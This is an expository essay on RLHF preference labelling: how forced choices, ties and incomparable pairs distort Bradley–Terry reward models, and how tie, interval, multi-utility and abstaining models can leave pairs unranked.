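Some economists and philosophers doubt that planners need so much precision. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) questions whether welfare economists are justified in treating people's fuzzy attitudes as precise. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) follow the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that a partial ranking can lead to practical solutions even when people don't fully agree, for example about climate policy or a pandemic.

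In the footpath example, the council needs a single figure only if closing the path is worth between £20,000 and £50,000 to everyone else. If the closure were worth £60,000, the council could pay every resident more than £50 and still have a net gain, so it would not need to choose between £20 and £50. If the closure were worth only £15,000, no framing would justify it. Even when the gain falls between £20,000 and £50,000, the council may be able to change the plan. A cheaper design that raised the gain above £50,000 would let it decide without choosing a single figure.

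## Which preference labels carry information?

Developers of language models also turn people's preferences into single figures. They show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and record each choice as a preference label. They use the labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

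The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers use the formula in reverse. If a share p of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

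The formula gives every pair of answers a gap, including pairs that an annotator cannot rank. Many annotation forms also require a choice between such answers. Forced choices made Nielsen and Rigotti's participants less consistent.

### What a forced label means

Suppose answer A is short and clear, and answer B is long and thorough. A label for B can mean three different things:

| Annotators' view | Labels for B | Fitted gap |
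|---|---|---|
| Sure that B is better | 95% | 2.94 |
| Unsure, and pick at random | 50% | 0 |
| Unsure, and the format favours long answers | 70% | 0.85 |

In the first case, B's lead is part of the stable core. In the second, the model treats the answers as equally good, although the annotators never said so. In the third, the model fits a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, that comes from the format, perhaps because annotators have little time and take length as a sign of effort.

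If the format instead favoured whichever answer was on the left, developers could remove the tilt by randomising the order. But a tilt towards long answers follows B wherever it appears. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes such tilts with a formula for the log-odds of a label:

log-odds = η + β × (true difference in value)

η is the tilt, and β is how much the annotator attends to the true difference. In the third case, β is zero and η is 0.85. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores can fit this kind of tilt perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the scores reflect what people value.

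Training can then turn a mild lean among unsure annotators into a near certainty. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the starting model. The best model under this objective multiplies the starting odds of writing B instead of A by e^(gap/τ). If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, then with τ = 1 the trained model writes B 70% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

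### Close, incomparable or hidden

Labels that split evenly may come from a close call between two exact values or from a pair that people cannot rank. The small-improvement test should tell these apart. Suppose A⁺ is the same as A but without a distracting typo, and annotators prefer A⁺ to A 90% of the time. If A and B were close in value, A⁺ should also beat B about 90% of the time. If they are incomparable, fixing the typo hardly matters, and A⁺ might win only 52% of the time. No set of scores can fit the second pattern. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit is:

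| Comparison | Labels | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over A | 90% | 77% |
| A⁺ over B | 52% | 65% |
| A over B | 50% | 37% |

The model now wrongly predicts that people prefer B to A. Real cases may be less clear-cut, because people who choose based on whatever consideration comes to mind will respond a little to small improvements.

Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, for patterns that scores cannot fit. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is real but small, and pooling votes from different users and prompts could have caused it.

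Labels can also split evenly because a large difference is hard to see. If one answer contains a subtle but dangerous error, annotators may not notice it. In Xing's formula, a true difference of 4 with β = 0.1 gives a 60–40 split, and so does a difference of 0.4 with β = 1. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases. Annotators would need more time or help checking facts to do that.

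### Torn or indifferent

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formally models why a person might have no clear answer. The model assumes that people have several priorities, such as saving the most years of life and protecting children, and add up the evidence for each option separately. A person is in conflict when the evidence for both options is strong and nearly equal, and indifferent when there is little evidence for either. "Indifferent" here covers small differences that the person does not care about, as well as exact equality.

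Suppose the evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B in one comparison, and 0.06 for A and 0.01 for B in another. Flanigan and Si count a person as indifferent if the total is below one threshold, and as in conflict if the gap, as a share of the total, is below another. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person is in conflict in the first comparison and indifferent in the second. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, which is 0.05 in both, so at the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations it predicts that 62% of labels will favour A in each comparison. They prove that standard score models are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and each comparison can be judged on its own.

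To find out how much forced answers matter, they simulated people choosing between candidates with five features. A learner tried to work out how much weight each person gave each feature, assuming that Bradley–Terry was correct. When people were torn or indifferent, they used one of three rules:

| How unsure people answer | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
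| Follow their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the value at stake. Forced labels were good enough for typical decisions but could lead to serious mistakes in rare ones. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if anyone reads them as a description of what people value.

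Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 (out of a maximum of 2) after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always picked a winner exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. An "unsure" answer is useful because it shows that the evidence is nearly balanced or very weak, while a winner shows only which side is ahead. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing to a single "unsure" option. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were unsure about nearly everything.

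These gains depend on simulated people who report their doubts honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might answer "unsure" to save effort, and that the gains may be smaller if the learner cannot choose which questions to ask. They have some evidence that the doubts are real. In transcripts of 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney, 18 people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

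Some people know what overall result they want but are unsure about single comparisons. Suppose there are two goods to give to two people who need help, and an annotator wants each person to get one. The annotator has no reason to favour either person when asked who should get the first good, or when asked who should get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal how much the annotator values giving each person one good.

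### Does confidence predict agreement?

Annotators seem to repeat strong preferences more reliably than weak ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their models only on the "much better" labels.

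Larger datasets are less informative about this than their size suggests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five ratings for each of more than 40,000 comparisons, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for "equal". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) set aside one annotator at a time. When the others all favoured the same answer, the annotator set aside agreed with them 96% of the time if their average preference was weak and 100% of the time if it was stronger.

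The 100% probably comes from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the comparison if these were still more than 2 points apart. For example, they removed a comparison if the ratings were 2, 2 and −1, so the dataset could not show an annotator disagreeing with a stronger preference. If the ratings were 1, 1 and −1, the average rounded to zero, and the dataset recorded a tie that none of the three annotators had reported.

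Confidence also falls when an annotator's criteria conflict, as Flanigan and Si's account predicts. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of music on quality and on how well each piece followed instructions. Their average confidence was about 3.7 when the same piece won on both criteria, and 3.2 to 3.3 when a different piece won on each.

How often annotators express doubt depends partly on the form they fill out and on their training. People in the memory study answered "about the same" in 18% of judgments, while Chatbot Arena users call 30% to 40% of contests a draw. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one company said "slightly better" more often than those from another, perhaps because the companies trained them differently, although the first group's prompts may also have been easier. Annotators in one group may therefore choose "slightly better" when they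 are as confident as annotators in another group who choose "better".

### Should developers drop unsure labels?

Some results seem to favour dropping uncertain labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a larger model on the labels. Training on only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident gave an accuracy of 71.3, compared with 63.2 for all its labels and 61.8 for human labels. However, the labels were selected by the small model's confidence, which may have little to do with human doubt.

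*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated ambiguous labels by giving some pairs a random preference probability between 40% and 60%. The reward model became worse as the researchers changed more pairs. But the new probabilities did not depend on the true scores, so the simulation assumes that ambiguous labels carry no information.

Critics of dropping unsure labels object that these labels still show that two answers are close, and that dropping them biases the sample. In the example where the evidence was 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, Flanigan and Si's model predicts that about 71% of answers are "unsure", 20% favour A and 9% favour B. If developers drop the unsure answers, the remaining labels favour A by 70 to 30, and the fitted gap is 0.86 when it should be 0.5. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner that dropped unsure answers still had an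 error of 0.34 after 100 questions, more than 20 times as large as when it used them.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. Less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

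The objection is right about bias, but an unsure label does not always mean that two answers are close, because people may be torn between answers that differ greatly. Draws are also a poor guide to how close two models are. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws were more common for very easy or highly objective questions, but hardly more common when the models had similar ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. These results are about the models rather than the individual answers, since two answers to an easy question may be equally good.

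Developers can avoid both problems by discarding the forced winner but keeping the "unsure" answer, provided their model can represent it, as tie and interval models can. Giving unsure labels less weight is not enough. Halving the weight of every label for a pair reduces the pair's influence on the rest of the model, but a 70–30 split still gives a gap of 0.85.

Khorasani and colleagues instead train the model to assign larger gaps to stronger preferences. A reward model scored the resulting answers higher than those from ordinary training in 65% to 68% of comparisons. But the researchers also adjusted for answer length and each prompt's uncertainty, so it is unclear how much the strength labels helped.

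### What to record with each label

A bare winner does not show which of these situations produced it. Developers could find out more by recording a few other things:

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Whether the annotator is sure, separately from how much better the winner is | A small but sure preference from a doubtful one |
| "Equal", "torn" or "cannot judge" when there is no winner | Equality, conflict and missing information |
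| The order, length and layout of the answers, and the wording of the question | A preference from a tilt in the format |
| Each annotator's own answers, before any averaging | One person's doubt from disagreement between people |
| The time allowed and any help with checking facts | A close call from a hidden difference |

The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) already separates "tie" from "both bad / cannot judge", but an annotator who is torn between two responses would not know which to tick. Individual answers matter because confident annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset with four annotators per comparison and found that they disagreed about the winner in about 39% of cases, even after leaving out comparisons where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

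Developers should also repeat some comparisons on another day, with the answers in the opposite order and the question worded differently. One annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Any one of these ratings would have looked like a real preference on its own. Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeats would give developers some idea of which labels to trust.

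## How can reward and ranking models leave pairs unranked?

A developer who records "unsure" judgments needs a model that can use them, and a standard reward model can't. It gives each answer one score, and learned scores are almost never equal, so it ranks practically every pair. Forcing two scores to be equal would only represent indifference. Researchers have tried adding a "tie" outcome, putting a range around each score, giving each answer several scores, and letting the model abstain.

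### Adding a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry formula to ties more than fifty years ago. Let d be A's score minus B's. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−d)) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^d)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. In Davidson's model of 1970,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)) and P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

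In both, a higher ν makes ties more common. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges notice a difference only above some threshold, much as in Luce's semiorders. Davidson wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to stay the same as under Bradley–Terry. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) later extended his formula to comparisons of more than two items. The table sets ν so that equal answers tie half the time (3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson):

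| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds both formulas to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. Training then pushes two answers' scores apart when one is clearly preferred and pulls them together when the answers are tied.

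In this early work, the researchers tested the method on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure picked out the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner, did worse when the tied pairs were added. The two versions of DPO that allow ties did about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, stayed closer to the starting model, and were better at recognising ties. On new Chinese–English sentences, the Rao–Kupper rule correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties when the model had been trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs. When the model had been trained with the Rao–Kupper version on both kinds of pair, the rule identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

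More recent experiments use ties to stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Only price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determined which hotel was better, but seven other details, such as the building's age, also tended to favour the better hotel in the training data. In the test, those details favoured the worse one. The researchers added ties between two versions of a hotel that differed only in the seven details. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so they selected the ties with the largest score gaps. With 500 of these ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a similar task with irrelevant emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

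How ties are handled does not always make a difference. *RENEW* (2026) used 10,000 preference labels to train models to predict what happens next in puzzle games. It compared dropping ties with labelling them 50–50, and most differences were within the margin of error.

### Why a tie is not an unranked pair

In the hotel and puzzle experiments, the tied options were equal in every way that mattered. A tie model represents only this kind of tie, because the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the two options' scores. It therefore doesn't distinguish a pair that an annotator calls equal from a pair that an annotator cannot rank.

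Suppose annotators compare the short, clear answer A from the last section, the same answer without its typo (A⁺), and the long, thorough answer B. They prefer A⁺ to A 90% of the time, but say "unsure" half the time when they compare either of them with B. Under Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, the 90% preference requires A⁺ to score about 3.3 higher than A. If B has the same score as A, the model predicts only 9% ties between A⁺ and B. If B's score is halfway between those of A and A⁺, the model predicts 31% ties in both comparisons with B, but it also predicts that A⁺ beats B 63% of the time and loses 6% of the time.

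When annotators are unsure, labelling the comparison as a tie also trains the model on an exact trade-off that they never stated. For A and B to get equal scores, B's extra detail must count for exactly as much as A's extra clarity.

### Giving each answer a range

A reward model can also predict a range of rewards for each answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) models each answer's reward as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two rewards then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Suppose A's reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. B's mean is 0.1 higher, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.78, so B has only a 55% chance of having the higher reward.

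*RewardUQ* (2026) gives each answer an interval of r ± βu, where r is the predicted reward, u its estimated uncertainty and β a scaling factor. It counts a prediction as confident only if the two answers' intervals do not overlap, which is the rule for an interval order. The researchers compared four ways of estimating u. Two train several versions of part of a model and measure how much their scores differ, one randomly switches off parts of a single model, and one calculates how tightly the data constrain the weights of the model's final layer. The researchers trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on the standard RewardBench test set.

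The researchers compared the methods using a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. The calculation from the final layer scored highest in most settings, but not after training on the smallest dataset. This method did considerably better when it started from a model already trained to score answers. As models grew, the score improved by less and less, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

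### Scarce data or a doubtful person?

These intervals mostly measure what the model has not yet learned, while an imprecision range measures what a person cannot decide. In the final-layer method, each answer has a list of features z, and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here λ is a constant, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the winning and losing answers in each comparison. Swapping the winner and loser leaves H unchanged, so every comparison reduces the uncertainty, whichever answer won. Suppose two answers differ by one unit on a single feature, and λ = 1. After n comparisons of them, the uncertainty about their gap is 1/√(n + 1), or 0.1 after 99 comparisons and 0.01 after 9,999, even if the labels split exactly in half. With enough data, the method will therefore give almost equal scores to two answers that nobody can rank, with very little uncertainty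 about the gap between them.

More labels can show which kind of doubt a developer is dealing with:

| Source of doubt | What more labels on the same pair do |
|---|---|
| Few labels | The model's range shrinks and a preference may emerge |
| One person is unsure | The same person still answers "unsure", or changes their answer |
| People disagree | Each person answers consistently, but the answers differ |

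Some methods assume that enough data will always show which option people prefer. The method in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) keeps collecting human judgements on two models until one is the clear winner. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that takes about 100 judgements if people prefer one model 60% of the time, and about 9,600 if they prefer it 51% of the time. If they are evenly split, the process may never find a true winner. A model meant to learn a person's own range needs the individual records described in the last section.

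### Several reward functions that must agree

A model can also give each answer several scores and rank one answer above another only if every score agrees, which is the same rule as for a set of utilities. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents an early method that learns both the hidden utilities and how many there are. It learns from choices in which people may keep several options, and drops an option only if another is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one.

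*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applied such a model to 160 choices a student made between pictures of ellipses. The model learned two utilities and predicted the student's choices with 84% accuracy. In some pairs, each ellipse scored higher on a different utility, so the model left the pair unranked. The data don't show what either utility stands for, so a developer would have to work that out before explaining why the model left a pair unranked.

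For the three answers, suppose one reward function represents a reader in a hurry and the other a careful reader:

| | Hurried reader | Careful reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A⁺ (short, typo fixed) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| B (long) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Different rules then rank the pairs differently:

| Rule | A⁺ and A | A and B | A⁺ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | A⁺ | B | A⁺ |
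| Intervals must not overlap | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Both readers must agree | A⁺ | Unranked | Unranked |
| Hurried reader comes first | A⁺ | A | A⁺ |

The average ranks every pair, and fixing one typo moves the short answer from below B to above it. Each answer's interval runs from its lower score to its higher one. The intervals for A and A⁺ overlap even though both readers prefer A⁺, so that rule leaves the pair unranked. Only the rule that both readers must agree ranks A⁺ above A and leaves the other two pairs unranked. The rule in the last row also ranks every pair. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes a way to learn reward functions in this kind of strict order, where a lower-ranked function matters only when all the functions above it are tied.

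Narrower intervals would not solve the problem once we add a fourth answer, B⁺, which is B with its own typo fixed. Suppose B⁺ beats B and A⁺ beats A, but no short answer can be ranked against a long one. If B's interval overlaps A⁺'s, part of it must lie above all of A's. B⁺'s interval lies above all of B's, so B⁺ would have to beat A, even though the two can't be ranked. So no set of intervals can fit all these comparisons, but two reward functions can.

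Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of reward functions grows. If each function ranked pairs at random, independently of the others, two functions would agree on half of all pairs, five on about 6% and ten on about 0.2%. Real reward functions agree more often than that, but a developer who adds one for every possible concern could still end up with a model that ranks very few pairs.

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) shows how to describe the rankings that remain possible when values are known only as intervals. Non-overlapping intervals give a partial order, and the full rankings compatible with the data are those that keep every comparison in it. The same method applies to the order that the two readers agree on. A⁺ must come above A, but B can come first, in the middle or last, so three rankings are possible.

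### Rankers that abstain

A ranking model can also rank only the pairs for which its estimated risk of error is fairly low. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) turn an existing ranker's scores into probabilities that the first item is better, the second is better, or the two tie. They estimate the risk of error as 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. The user decides what share of pairs the model must rank, say 80%. They then use a separate set of pairs to find the risk level that 80% of pairs fall below, and the model leaves pairs above that level unranked.

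The researchers tested this on four collections of search results, each with 106 to more than 30,000 queries, and had the model rank between 70% and 99% of pairs. Accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but stayed flat for a baseline that abstained at random. The share of pairs the model ranked was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. But when the researchers measured doubt by entropy, which reflects how evenly the probability is spread over all three outcomes, the Bradley–Terry version did worse than abstaining at random.

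Abstaining here differs from predicting a tie. Under Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, a tie is most likely when two scores are equal. The ranker's prediction is least certain at a gap of about 0.85, where "A wins" and "tie" each have a 44% chance, so it abstains there first, when it can't distinguish a small difference from none. With only one score per item, it still can't represent two items that are good in different ways.

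Language models acting as judges can also abstain. *SCOPE* (2026) sets the threshold for abstaining so that the expected share of errors among the judgements a model makes stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The guarantee holds even for a poor judge, provided the pairs used to set the threshold are like the new ones. If people label a pair at random because they cannot rank it, any judge will disagree with half of those labels, so abstaining is the only way to avoid errors on that pair.

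Whether a language model recognises an unranked pair can depend on how the question is asked, as it does for people. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models partial orders and asked about pairs that the orders left unranked. When the models answered in their own words, accuracy varied widely, and one Claude 4.5 model got most of these questions wrong. All four were almost perfect when the questions were multiple choice.

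Experiments that force a choice can't detect a model's ability to leave pairs unranked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks models to pick a winner from each pair, in both orders and with several wordings, and discards any answer that doesn't name one.

### Cycles are a different problem

Models for cyclic preferences also go beyond one score per answer, but they deal with pairs that people can rank. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If each answer had a single score, the three score gaps around the cycle would add up to zero, but the gaps calculated from these preferences add up to 3 ln 2, or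 about 2.1.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) avoids this by giving each pair its own number, U. The method repeatedly moves from the current answer to another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. It can also fit the pattern with the typo, by setting U to ln 9 for A⁺ over A and to 0 for both comparisons with B. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often, the trained model will write A⁺ 48% of the time, B 36% and A 16%. But U = 0 only means that people are equally likely to choose either answer. It does not show whether they consider the answers equal or cannot rank them.

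### Training needs a direction

Training changes a model in whatever direction improves its score, and an unranked pair does not supply one. Many methods that represent uncertainty therefore turn it back into a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each reward with a distribution, and then derives one "effective reward" from it for training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) makes training more cautious where rewards are more uncertain. For a normal distribution, a common cautious formula is

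effective reward = μ − σ²/(2θ)

where a lower θ means more caution. With θ = 0.5, an answer with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 1.55, while one with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 1.59. The formula reverses their order. This may be sensible when the uncertainty comes from scarce data. When it comes from the person, the formula is a completion rule, much like the fixed weight in the Hurwicz rule, and θ is a value judgement.

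Developers could instead train only on improvements that every reward function supports. In the example, the model would learn to fix typos in both short and long answers without being trained to favour either length. DPO can do something similar for a single pair. Chen and colleagues show that if people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal DPO model keeps the starting model's odds of writing one rather than the other. This resembles Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo.

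It does not work for all three answers at once. If A and A⁺ both keep their starting odds against B, they also keep them against each other, and the model never learns to fix the typo. A model fitted to all three comparisons cannot match them all, so it learns too weak a preference for A⁺ over A, as in the last section. Leaving out the comparisons with B would avoid this, but a model with one score per answer would still rank B based on what it had learned from other pairs.

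Once in use, a system can respond to an unranked pair by asking for more information, which helps most when the doubt comes from scarce data. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) choose some comparisons by how uncertain the model is about its predicted win rate, rather than by how close that rate is to 50%. This uncertainty falls as labels come in, so the method doesn't keep asking about pairs that people can't rank. In a simulated search for the lowest point of a two-dimensional function, its final error was on average 44% smaller than that of a standard Bayesian method. If the person is unsure, it may be better to ask whether they want a quick answer or a thorough one.

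The system can also defer, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as passing such cases to a human expert or a more powerful model. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes deferral, where the developer applies a confidence threshold to a finished prediction, from an "I don't know" answer that the model learns in training. A developer could train a model to give that answer directly from annotators' "unsure" labels. But deferring assumes that the expert or the other model knows better. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people can break ties correctly, and an expert who is also torn between the two options will only add another arbitrary label.

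Keeping both options is often the simplest solution. A chatbot can offer both A⁺ and B, and a search engine can list both and let the user choose. This is impossible when the system has only one place to give or has to act immediately.

In those cases, developers can set a rule in advance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ranks answers to legal questions first by whether they rightly attempt an answer, then by whether the source documents support them, then by correctness and then by completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the comparison. If the documents do not contain the answer, only the first criterion counts, and declining to answer wins. The rule decided 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, and the researchers discarded the other 2,380 as ties.
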